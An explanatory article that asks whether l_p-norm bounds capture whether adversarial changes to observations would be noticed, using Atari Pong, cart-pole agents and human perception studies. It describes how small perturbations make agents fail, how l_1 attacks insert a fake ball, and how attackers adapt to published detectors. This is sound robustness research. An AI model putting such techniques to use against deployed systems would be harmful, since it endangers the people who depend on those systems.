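# Do l_p-norm bounds measure whether a changed observation would be noticed? The case of sequential decision-making

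## Agents, observations and norm-bounded changes

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. An observation attack alters what the agent receives from its camera or sensors, so that it acts on false information about its surroundings. Most researchers who study these attacks measure the size of an alteration with an l_p norm, a number they compute from the pixel or sensor values alone. If the number stays under a fixed limit, they usually call the alteration imperceptible. Critics object that the number does not measure whether people would notice the alteration or an automatic detector would pick it up, and that it does not depend on the order in which observations arrive.

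### An agent and its environment

In the Atari game Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down and tries to get a ball past its opponent. The true state is the position and motion of the ball and of both paddles. The agent gets only an observation of this state, here a video frame, and picks an action: up, down or stay. It picks using its policy, π, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. The agent gets a reward of +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. The return is the sum of these rewards over a whole game, and ranges from −21 if the agent loses every point to 21 if it wins every point.

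The other standard example is a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright, and gets one point for each step the pole stays up. Its observation is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing.

Theorists describe each game as a Markov decision process, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, write as (S, A, R, p, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, R gives the reward for a step, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A single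 frame of Pong is not enough to serve as the state, because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is heading. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, therefore fed their agents the last four frames together. Each frame had 84 by 84 grey pixels, which made 28,224 numbers in all.

### Changing what the agent observes

An attacker can interfere with an agent in several places. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. An observation attack touches the observations and leaves the rest alone. At time t it runs like this:

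- The agent receives o_t + δ_t in place of the true observation o_t. The difference δ_t is the perturbation.
- The agent acts on what it received: a_t = π(o_t + δ_t).
- The environment moves on from the true state: s_{t+1} follows p(· | s_t, a_t).

Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right, but the changed reading shows it leaning slightly to the left. The agent pushes the cart left, which tips the pole further to the right. The false reading lasts only one step, but the extra tilt is real, so the next observation will show a worse position even if the attacker does not alter it. A program that labels photographs does not have this problem, because a wrong label does not change the next photograph. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that perturbations of an agent "compound along trajectories".

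Norm-bounded changes to an agent's observations can make it fail completely. Zhang and colleagues tested a pole-balancing agent that scored 1000 without an attack and 92 under the strongest of their attacks. Their Pong agent fell from 21 to −21, the lowest possible score, although no pixel changed by more than one grey level out of 255.

### How large is a change?

A perturbation is a list of numbers, one for each pixel or reading. Take a picture of three pixels, and let an attacker brighten the first by 3 grey levels, leave the middle one alone and darken the last by 4. Then δ = (3, 0, −4), and the four usual measures of its size are these:

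- l_0 counts the entries that are not zero. Here it is 2.
- l_1 adds up the sizes of the entries, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|. Here it is 3 + 0 + 4 = 7.
- l_2 is ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). Here it is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.
- l_infinity is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. Here it is 4.

The l_1, l_2 and l_infinity norms come from one formula, (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p), with p equal to 1, equal to 2, or growing without limit. l_0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every entry does not change it. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure used. If the attacker instead darkens only the last pixel, by 6 levels, l_0 falls from 2 to 1 and l_1 from 7 to 6, but l_2 rises from 5 to 6 and l_infinity from 4 to 6.

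Under a norm bound ε, the attacker may show the agent any observation in the ε-ball around the true observation s, B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε}. This set is a round ball under l_2 and a cube under l_infinity, where each entry may change by up to ε independently of the others.

For images, the most familiar bound is 8/255 under l_infinity. Ordinary digital images store each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and researchers usually divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A bound of 8/255 therefore lets every pixel change by up to eight grey levels in either direction, about 3% of the way from black to white. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used this bound for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and it is still common. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues used bounds from 2/255 to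 16/255 in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026).

Sensor readings have no such common scale. The position of a cart is a length and the tilt of a pole is an angle, so a single ε bounds changes in quantities with different units. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies ε to the raw readings, so each environment needs its own budget. Zhang and colleagues normalised the readings first, and used ε = 0.3 on that scale for the pole-balancing agent that fell to 92. Under either convention, 0.3 for a pole is not comparable with 8/255 for an image.

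### How the bound came to stand for invisibility

Norm bounds were used on image classifiers before they were used on agents. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change, by l_2 norm, that would make a network put a picture in a wrong class. They named the results adversarial examples and called the changes imperceptible, based on sample pictures printed next to the originals. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

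In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the search for the smallest change with a fixed l_infinity limit, which they justified by the precision of stored images rather than by human vision. An 8-bit image discards differences finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer for two inputs that differ by less than that at every pixel. They argued that networks fail to do this because they add up so many inputs. If n pixels each change by ε in the worst direction and the average weight on a pixel has size m, the sum changes by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the l_infinity norm stays at ε.

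This is hard to fault as an argument about sensors. But the same paper also used ε = 0.25, about 64 grey levels, on handwritten digits, and justified this on the grounds that people can still read them. That is a much weaker standard, because a digit can be legible and still be visibly smeared with grey.

Later work kept the norm limit but mostly dropped the argument from sensor precision. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity", took the l_infinity ball as a natural candidate, and left fuller notions of similarity to future research. Their eight grey levels are eight times the step that Goodfellow's argument covers, so the claim that such changes are invisible has to rest on what people can see. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software library for testing classifiers, states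 the assumed link between norm and visibility most plainly when it says that larger values of ε "make the perturbation easier to detect by a human". This is surely right for a single perturbation that is scaled up or down. But it does not show that two different perturbations with the same norm are equally easy to see, which the bound also requires.

Huang and colleagues used the method on trained agents in Pong and three other Atari games. They described the limit on the size of the changes as "intended to make it less noticeable to a human observer". At an l_infinity limit of 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, the return fell by half or more in many cases. The old sensor argument applies here, because converting the changed frames to 8 bits makes them identical to the originals.

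To make the norms comparable, Huang and colleagues set the budget for their l_1 attacks to the total from changing every input by ε. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. For a given ε, these attacks did the most damage (in one figure the perturbation adds a fake ball), and Huang and colleagues suggest them for cases in which changes need not be imperceptible. Their paper, which introduced norm-bounded attacks on trained agents, therefore already allowed that a change could stay within its budget and still be visible.

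Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin were less cautious in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, where they treated the link between norm and imperceptibility as a matter of definition. They wrote that the choice of norm is important because "it defines how we measure the imperceptibility of the attack". They were more careful about which frames the attacker may change. Huang and colleagues had perturbed all four frames of the input at every step, although the agent had already received three of them. This amounts to editing the agent's memory, and because the attacker may change the same frame several times, the total change can exceed ε. Hussenot and colleagues changed only the newest frame, once. In Space Invaders, a perturbation bound of a tenth of a grey level was still enough to cut the return by more than half.

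### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues gave all this a mathematical frame. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process has six parts, (S, A, B, R, p, γ). The new one is B, which assigns to each state s a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show in its place. The attacker picks one of them, ν(s), and the agent acts on it. Their illustration is a car that plans its route from a GPS reading and hits a wall because it is not where the reading puts it. For a fixed policy, the expected return from state s under the worst possible attacker satisfies

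V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The false state ŝ appears only inside the policy. The reward and the next state both depend on the true s.

The definition describes B(s) as a set of "neighboring" states, near enough to s for the observation to stay meaningful, and does not require a norm. Zhang and colleagues introduce the l_infinity ball only in their experiments. They also assume that the attacker looks only at the current state, and they leave attackers with a memory to future work, so B(s) depends on s and not on what the agent observed a moment ago. An attacker may therefore show the pole leaning right, then left, then right again, faster than any real pole could swing, as long as each reading is within ε of the true value.

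In practice, the ball is mainly used for adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst inputs in the ball. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one optimisation inside another, min over θ of E[max over δ in the ball of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where θ is the network's weights and L is its loss on a picture x with the correct label y. The inner part finds the most damaging change that the bound allows, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the harm from that change. An early version cut the error of Goodfellow's network on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training worked badly on agents at first. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a Pong agent trained with half of its frames under attack still scored −21 when attacked, and its ordinary score fell from 21 to about 10. Adding a training penalty for any perturbation in the ball that changed the agent's choice of action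 kept the score under attack at 21. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) then trained the attacker too, alternating between it and the agent. By 2026 researchers had applied adversarial training to world models, which are networks that agents use to predict the results of actions when planning. Rathbun and colleagues attacked one on a task with a pole and a cart, this time with images and a budget of 16/255. In 63% of samples the model ranked a plan meant for a different scene above the right one, and adversarial training of the image encoder reduced this to 13%.

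This training makes an agent safer against changes inside the ball but offers no assurance about changes outside it. That matters little if the ball contains roughly the changes that would go unnoticed. Rathbun and colleagues still describe adversarial examples as "intended to be largely invisible to humans", while Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, say more cautiously that pixel norms are commonly used as a proxy for visual imperceptibility. Such a proxy can include changes that anyone would spot and exclude changes that no one would. When the observation is four numbers describing a pole on a cart, there may be no human viewer, only a program that checks whether the readings make sense.

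## What it means for a change to be imperceptible

Suppose an attacker changes the reported angle of the pole by a thousandth of a degree. A person watching the pole on a screen has no chance of noticing, but a program that also gets the true angle from a second sensor detects the change at once because the two numbers differ. So calling a change imperceptible makes little sense without stating who or what the observer is, what the observer compares the changed observation with, and how much time the observer has to look.

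Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used a pixel norm. About half of the 27 used it because earlier papers had, and none gave evidence that it matches what people see.

### Observer, reference and viewing time

Sen and colleagues imagine an inspector who checks each input for tampering before it reaches the classifier. For an agent, the inspector could be an operator at a screen, a monitoring program, or the agent itself if it has learned to predict its next observation. These observers miss different changes. The l_infinity norm suits a digital sensor, for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave. For a person, however, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that the number of changed pixels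 matters as well as the largest change.

The reference is whatever the observer compares the observation with. The most demanding reference is the original, shown alongside the changed observation. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that few real inspectors have it. A weaker reference is a general sense of what ordinary observations look like. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines imperceptibility this way, relative to the collection that the original came from. Many pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, are grainy and badly lit, so a changed picture with the same flaws can pass as one of them even if it would look odd elsewhere. An observer who watches an agent over time can also compare each observation with a prediction based on earlier ones. If the Pong ball was moving up and to the left a moment ago, it cannot now be in the opposite corner, and the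 observer can know this without seeing the true frame.

Viewing time matters because people miss things when they are hurried. Someone who studies a still Pong frame for a minute may easily find a faint smear that they would have almost no chance of finding in a running game. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add that it matters whether observers have a reason to look for differences. Participants in a study usually know that some of the pictures are altered, while an operator in the sixth hour of an uneventful shift may not be looking at all.

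### The just-noticeable difference

In psychology, the just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer notices. Sen and colleagues measured it by letting people adjust a photograph. Each key press made the change one step stronger, and participants stopped when the photograph first looked different from the original. They compared the two from memory but could go back to the original. To catch people who were pressing the key without looking, four of the trials switched to a very noisy picture at step 20. The analysis excluded anyone who stopped before step 18 or after step 22 on any of these trials, which left 42 of the 68 participants.

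Just-noticeable differences let us test the assumption behind norm bounds experimentally. Let r(x) be the just-noticeable difference of an image x. The hypothesis is that there is some p such that, for every image x, a typical observer notices a perturbation δ exactly when ‖δ‖_p ≥ r(x). The threshold r(x) may differ between images, but for any one image it must be the same for every kind of perturbation.

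In practice, there is no sharp threshold at r(x). The same person can notice a change on one viewing and miss it on the next because their attention varies. People also differ in how sure they must be before calling a picture different. In the key-pressing experiment, a cautious participant would press a few more times than a bold one with equally good eyesight, and so would record a larger just-noticeable difference.

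### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

Signal detection theory separates how well people can see a difference from how ready they are to report one. Suppose an observer looks at single Pong frames and answers "changed" or "unchanged" to each. The theory assumes that every frame gives the observer some impression of oddness. Changed frames seem odder on average, but the impression varies from frame to frame, so some unchanged frames seem odder than some changed ones. The observer answers "changed" whenever the oddness passes a certain level, called the criterion. That answer is a hit if the frame was changed and a false alarm if it wasn't.

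From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F one can calculate d-prime:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. The resulting d-prime is the distance between the average oddness of changed and unchanged frames, in standard deviations. A d-prime of zero means the observer cannot tell them apart.

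The first row below is an example from *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999). The second row shows the same observer after raising the criterion by one standard deviation, perhaps because a supervisor complained about false alarms. The third shows someone who guesses, answering "changed" most of the time.

| Observer | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
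| Lenient | 93% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Strict | 69% | 7% | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| Guessing | 69% | 69% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Comparing hit rates alone would lead us to conclude, wrongly, that the lenient observer sees better than the strict one and that the strict one sees no better than the guesser. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the same mistake in factories, where inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually the inspectors see as well as before but have become more reluctant to call an item faulty, so remedies aimed at their eyesight would fail.

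Human studies of image attacks often emphasize the hit rate, the share of changed images that people flag. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged single photographs of birds and flagged over 80% of those changed at 8/255. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four changed. Someone who called every picture perturbed would have had a hit rate of 100%. An 80% hit rate would mean a d-prime of 2.1 if participants also flagged 10% of the clean pictures, but 0.8 if they flagged half of them.

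*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that read both images and text, reports that people flagged 42% of the changed pictures at a bound of 16/255 and only 27.4% at 8/255. It concludes from the first figure that 58% pass a human check. But the hit rate alone doesn't show how well people could tell changed pictures from clean ones. A 42% hit rate would mean a d-prime of 1.4 if people had wrongly flagged 5% of the clean pictures, and zero if they had wrongly flagged 42%. The comparison between the two bounds is safer, because people flagged fewer changed pictures and more clean ones at 8/255 than at 16/255, so they did see the smaller changes less well.

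The same paper also compared four attacks at 16/255. Participants were told that exactly half of 40 pictures were perturbed, although all of them were, and had to pick the 20 worst. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. This is good evidence that attacks with the same l_infinity bound can differ greatly in visibility. It cannot show that any of them is invisible, because the instructions fixed the overall selection rate at 50% whatever people saw.

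One way to avoid the problem is to show people the original and the changed picture together and make them choose which was changed. A readiness to answer "changed" then does not help, and the share of correct answers measures sensitivity, as long as people do not favour one side. Under the usual assumptions this share is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z, so a d-prime of 2 gives 92% correct. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), people compared 30 pairs of face photographs at each bound and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. If they had to choose one picture of each pair, that is a d-prime of only about 0.4. At 4/255 they were right 35% of the time, which the paper treats as chance, although guessing between two pictures would give 50%.

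A test that asks people which of two pictures was altered has to require them to pick one. *IAP* (2025) reports that 28 people with a background in machine learning detected its altered patches in only 4.2% of pairs. But they could also answer that both pictures looked clean, as an unsure person naturally would, so the 4.2% can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between left and right. The same people detected 94.5% of the patches made by an older method, which does count in the paper's favour.

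D-prime is independent of the criterion only if the oddness of changed frames and the oddness of unchanged frames follow normal curves of equal width, and yes-or-no answers alone cannot show whether they do. A high d-prime in a study also doesn't mean that an operator will catch an attack. Suppose ten frames in 10,000 are changed and the operator judges each frame separately. The lenient observer in the table would find nine of the ten but raise over 3,000 false alarms. With a criterion strict enough to cut false alarms to about 13, the same observer would find only one or two of the ten.

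### Four meanings of "unnoticed"

So far, "unnoticed" has meant that an observer does not see that anything has changed. Researchers also use "imperceptible" for changes that leave the content of a picture intact, for pictures that look normal, and for inputs that no detector picks up. Gilmer and colleagues separated several of these in 2018 by sorting attackers into five classes:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker starts from an input chosen at random, and people must be unable to tell the changed version from it.
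- **Content-preserving perturbation.** Any change is allowed if the content survives. Pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers do not mind.
- **Non-suspicious input.** There need be no original at all, but the input must look real to a person. A banned visitor in disguise has to get past the guards as well as the face-recognition cameras.
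- **Content-constrained input.** The input must carry something, such as the advertisement in a spam email, and may otherwise look like anything.
- **Unconstrained input.** Anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

Statistical detectability is a separate matter, because it concerns what a program can find by comparing many inputs. A change can meet one of these standards and fail another, as these examples from Pong and driving show:

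| Changed observation | Indistinguishable from the original | Same content | Not suspicious | Not statistically detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong frame with every pixel one grey level lighter or darker at random | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pong frame with light and dark reversed | No | Yes | No | No |
| Road scene with a pedestrian neatly painted out | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Genuine picture of the same junction on another day, with the light green instead of red | No | No | Yes | Yes |

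People don't notice the noise in the first example, but because Pong has a flat background, a program can find it immediately by counting how often each grey value occurs. In the last example, the substituted picture is real. If such pictures are as varied as ordinary ones, any test that looks only at single frames will flag both equally often, so its d-prime is zero. But a passenger who looks out of the window can see that the light is red, and a program that compares each frame with the previous one may detect that the light in the picture turned green too suddenly.

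Detectability also depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker settles on a method first, the defender can collect examples of its output and train a detector on them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can adapt to the detector, which is how Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors. Anyone who claims that an attack is undetectable should therefore name the detector and say whether its designers had seen the attack.

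Fazlija and colleagues define an imperceptible change with separate conditions for content and suspicion. Most people must give the changed picture the same label as the original, and the average rating of how modified it looks must be within a tolerance Δ of the average for unmodified pictures. They set Δ to 0.2. Comparing the ratings with those for unmodified pictures accounts for false alarms. In a test with 346 participants, none of six attacks without a pixel-norm limit was imperceptible under this definition. Three of the attacks alter colours and three use image generators.

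### Sufficiency, necessity and calibration

A distance between images is a substitute for asking observers whether they notice a change, and there are three ways to test whether it is a good one. With the observer, the reference and the viewing time fixed, a change counts as unnoticed if d-prime stays below a small agreed value. Let D(x, x′) be the distance between the original observation x and the changed one x′, and let ε be the threshold on that distance.

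- **Sufficiency:** if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, the change goes unnoticed.
- **Necessity:** if the change goes unnoticed, D(x, x′) ≤ ε.
- **Calibration:** one value of ε works for all images and tasks.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) state the first two in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, but for images that look alike rather than for changes that go unnoticed. They judged whether two images look alike by asking separate groups of people what each one showed, which tests whether people see the same content in both. If people take a changed 3 for an 8, the change is not subtle, so the method can prove that a threshold is insufficient. It cannot prove that a threshold is sufficient, because people may give both images the same label and still see that one is covered in noise.

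A threshold is sufficient only if every change under it is imperceptible, including changes that no current attack produces. An attack can therefore produce imperceptible changes even though its threshold is insufficient, as Sharif and colleagues note about earlier work. Examples of imperceptible changes thus do not show that a threshold is sufficient.

Almost any distance can pass the sufficiency test if ε is small enough, because at ε = 0 a norm bound allows no change at all. The necessity test is much harder to pass. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole image by one pixel, which people barely notice even though the change is large in any l_p norm. In Pong, such a shift turns background pixels at the front edge of the ball into ball pixels, so the l_infinity norm of the change is the full difference in brightness between ball and background, far above 8/255. A bound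 loose enough to include the shift would also let an attacker erase the ball.

Calibration can fail even if the distance is perfect on each image separately. Suppose people notice noise at 4 grey levels on Pong's flat background and at 12 on a gravel road. A single threshold must be below 4 to be sufficient for both images, but it then excludes changes between 4 and 12 that nobody would notice on gravel. Sufficiency requires ε to be no higher than the smallest r(x), and necessity requires it to be no lower than the largest, so a single threshold can satisfy both only if r(x) is the same for every image. One could instead set a threshold for each image, but Sharif and colleagues note that this requires either an automatic method or a person to judge every image.

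Combining two distances helps only partly. Requiring a change to be small on both may restore sufficiency by excluding visible changes, but it still excludes every unnoticed change that either distance excluded. Requiring it to be small on at least one can allow more changes, but it still allows every visible change that either distance allowed.

### Is sufficiency enough for security?

To show that an agent is vulnerable, a paper that presents an attack seems to need only a bound that is sufficient for a change to go unnoticed. If every change within ε goes unnoticed, then so does the one that made the agent lose, and it does not matter if the bound leaves out other unnoticed changes.

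Sufficiency is not enough for the defender, because an attacker can use changes outside the ball that adversarial training covers. Sharif and colleagues cite defences that were designed for norm-bounded changes and failed against slight rotations and shifts. Reducing ε until the bound is sufficient makes this worse, because the training then covers fewer of the changes that people would miss. A defender worried about unnoticed changes therefore needs the bound to be necessary. The defender would also like it to be sufficient, since training an agent to ignore changes that alter its situation is wasteful and possibly harmful.

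Gilmer and colleagues question whether attackers need to go unnoticed at all. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes and did not find a convincing one. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. On this view, even a perfect measure of human perception would do little for security.

They do grant that a less visible attack may go undiscovered for longer. This probably matters more for agents than for the classifiers they had in mind, because an agent often has to receive false observations for many steps before it fails, and an operator who becomes suspicious early can switch it off. The operator will seldom have the true observations to compare with. An attacker who needs time therefore gains more from making each observation look normal and follow plausibly from the last than from keeping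 it close to the original.

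## Why pixel norms fail for single images

The size of a change, as measured by a pixel norm, is a poor guide to whether people notice it, even in a single still picture. Pixel norms should work best in this case, because an inspector who has both the original and the changed picture can compare them, just as the norm does.

Suppose people notice one change to an image, a, but miss another, b, although ‖a‖ is no larger than ‖b‖. Then no limit ε on the norm can allow b and exclude a. If ε is at least ‖b‖, the limit allows a, so meeting it is not sufficient for a change to go unnoticed. If ε is below ‖b‖, the limit excludes b, so meeting it is not necessary either.

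The case against pixel norms is that such pairs are common and the resulting errors serious. It rests on four premises:

1. Researchers use the norm bound to decide which changes would go unnoticed.
2. A norm depends only on how much each pixel changes, and not on where those pixels are or what the picture shows there.
3. Whether people notice a change depends on where it is and what the picture shows.
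4. The bounds now in use allow changes that people notice.

The first premise does not hold for some papers, which use a norm bound only to limit the size of the change so that comparisons between attacks are fair. But a fifth of the papers using pixel norms in Sen and colleagues' survey assumed, without evidence, that norms match human perception.

The second premise follows from how l_p norms are calculated. Shuffling the entries of a perturbation or flipping their signs doesn't change any l_p norm. Four changed pixels therefore have the same norm whether they form a ball or are scattered across the screen. The experiments on people are also evidence against trying to fix this by giving more weight to the pixels that matter most.

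### A bar, some noise and a ball

In a simplified game frame of 84 by 84 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a decorative white bar runs from top to bottom of a black background, and a white ball of four pixels is in play. An attacker could move the bar sideways by one pixel, turning 84 pixels black and 84 white. The attacker could instead add noise that shifts every pixel up or down by 8/255, or delete the ball.

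| Change | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity | Alters the game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar moves by one pixel | 168 | 168 | 13.0 | 1 | No |
| Noise of 8/255 on every pixel | 7,056 | 221 | 2.6 | 0.03 | No |
| Ball disappears | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 1 | Yes |

(Strictly, noise can only go both ways if the background is a little lighter than black and the white a little darker than full white. Allowing for this shrinks the l_1, l_2 and l_infinity figures for the bar and the ball by about 6% and leaves the order as it is.)

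Moving the bar is the largest change in l_2 norm and deleting the ball is the smallest, but only deleting the ball alters the game. An l_2 limit loose enough to allow the noise would also let the attacker delete the ball. Deleting the ball is also the smallest change in l_0 norm, while the noise is the largest because it changes all 7,056 pixels. An l_0 limit that allowed the bar to move would also let the attacker delete 42 such balls.

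Under l_infinity, deleting the ball and moving the bar both have the maximum size of 1, about 32 times the size of the noise. A bound of 8/255 therefore allows the noise and forbids the deletion, but it also forbids the harmless movement of the bar. It forbids the deletion only because the ball is bright. If the ball were eight grey levels lighter than the background, the attacker could erase it without exceeding the bound. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road may be nearly that faint.

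The same problem arises with real pictures. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a set of slides by Goodfellow, shows the closest pairs of handwritten digits from different classes. The closest pair under l_0 is a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 pixels, and the closest under l_1 is a 7 and a 9. Under l_0, l_1 and l_2, a digit can be closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself. Under l_infinity, the 3 and the 7 are as far apart as two pictures can be, and the 7 and the 9 are almost as far apart. This counts in favour of l_infinity, at least for noise.

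A figure in Huang and colleagues' paper uses two examples from Pong to show how much the choice of norm matters for a trained agent. In both, the agent picks a good move on the original frame, but on the changed frame it misses the ball and loses the point. With an l_infinity limit, the change is so faint that storing the frame in the usual 8 bits per pixel erases it. With an l_1 limit, the most damaging change is a fake ball lower on the screen than the real one.

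The fake ball appears because an l_1 limit caps only the total change, so the attack can put all of it into the few pixels that most affect the agent's choice. Huang and colleagues allowed a total of about 28 at ε = 0.001. If that total is spread evenly over the agent's inputs, its l_2 norm is 0.17 and nobody can see the change. If it all goes into 28 pixels, the l_1 norm is the same, but the l_2 norm is 5.3 and the change can be as plain as the real ball.

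A change that alters the game may still go unnoticed. A bystander could easily overlook four missing pixels, though someone following the play would see at once that the ball was gone. The frame therefore shows only that norms do not measure what matters to the agent. Testing whether they measure what people notice requires experiments with people.

### What people notice at equal norms

Sen and colleagues used the key-pressing experiment to test every l_p norm at once. They took three colour photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each made of 268,203 numbers from 0 to 255, and tested ten kinds of change on each photograph. Two came from standard attacks, and the other eight were simple patterns that changed s of the numbers by the same amount a.

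A pattern that changes s numbers by the same amount a has the l_p norm a·s^(1/p). Two patterns that change equally many numbers by the same amount therefore have equal norms for every p. If any l_p norm matches what people see, they should notice both patterns at the same a. Sen and colleagues changed the red values of 288 pixels in the cat image. The typical participant noticed the change at 62 grey levels when the pixels were scattered at random, but at 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes.

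This result is evidence against every value of p, but it does not show why changes to the eyes were easier to notice. People may look at eyes first, or they may find a cluster of changed pixels easier to see than scattered ones. The gaps were often wider for particular norms. Each row below gives the typical sizes, under one norm, at which people first noticed two changes to the same photograph. If the norm matched perception, the two sizes would be about equal.

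| Norm | Photograph | One change | Size when noticed | Another change | Size when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | Panda | Attack on the whole picture | 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels | 8,928 |
| l_2 | Macaw | Attack on the whole picture | 1,049 | Every value shifted equally towards mid-grey | 4,402 |
| l_infinity | Cat | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 | Square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 |

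The l_0 norm fails for a simpler reason. It counts the changed pixels but doesn't measure how much each one changes. For most of the patterns, making the same pixels brighter or darker turned an unnoticed change into a noticed one, even though the l_0 norm stayed the same.

The panda image also counts against using a weighted norm. People noticed a change to a large square in the middle of the picture at about 6 grey levels, but they noticed a change to the whole picture only at about 9.5. The whole-picture change includes the square, so any norm, with any weights, must rate it at least as large at the same strength, even though people found it harder to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

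Three other measures also failed. Earth mover's distance, which Sen and colleagues computed from how often each pixel value occurs, gave very different thresholds for changes to a small rectangle and to the whole picture. SSIM, which scores the similarity of local structure, gave very different thresholds for a whole-picture shift and an attack. The last measure was distance in the internal representation of Inception V3, a neural network that classifies images. On the macaw image, people noticed scattered red dots at a distance of 1.8 but an attack only at 13.6. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the attack is designed to change what that network computes.

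A formula as simple as an l_p norm is very unlikely to match human vision exactly, but it could still be useful, so Sen and colleagues also tested which measure came closest. For each photograph, they collected all the versions that participants had called just noticeable and checked how much each measure varied across them, after adjusting for its scale. A perfect measure would not vary. The rarely used l_3 norm varied least of all the measures they tried, though still considerably. Norms therefore carry some information about visibility, but it is hard to say how much from a study of three photographs and 42 people. The participants also watched each change grow step by step, which an inspector would not do.

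In 2018, Sharif and colleagues fixed the norm and compared changes designed to fool only a network with changes designed to mislead people as well. Each of their 399 participants chose one of ten labels for each of 25 small pictures. Separate groups saw the originals, the pictures meant to fool only the network, and those meant to mislead people too. For the last set, a researcher edited the images of digits by hand and a program altered the colour photographs. The table gives the share of correct labels.

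| Limit | Pictures | People | Original | Fools only the network | Misleads people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0: about 5% of pixels | Digits | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2: 6 | Colour photographs | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_infinity: 0.1 | Colour photographs | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

No hand-edited digit got its original label from most people. They were not guessing, since their average confidence was 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.47 in the most confident of the other groups.

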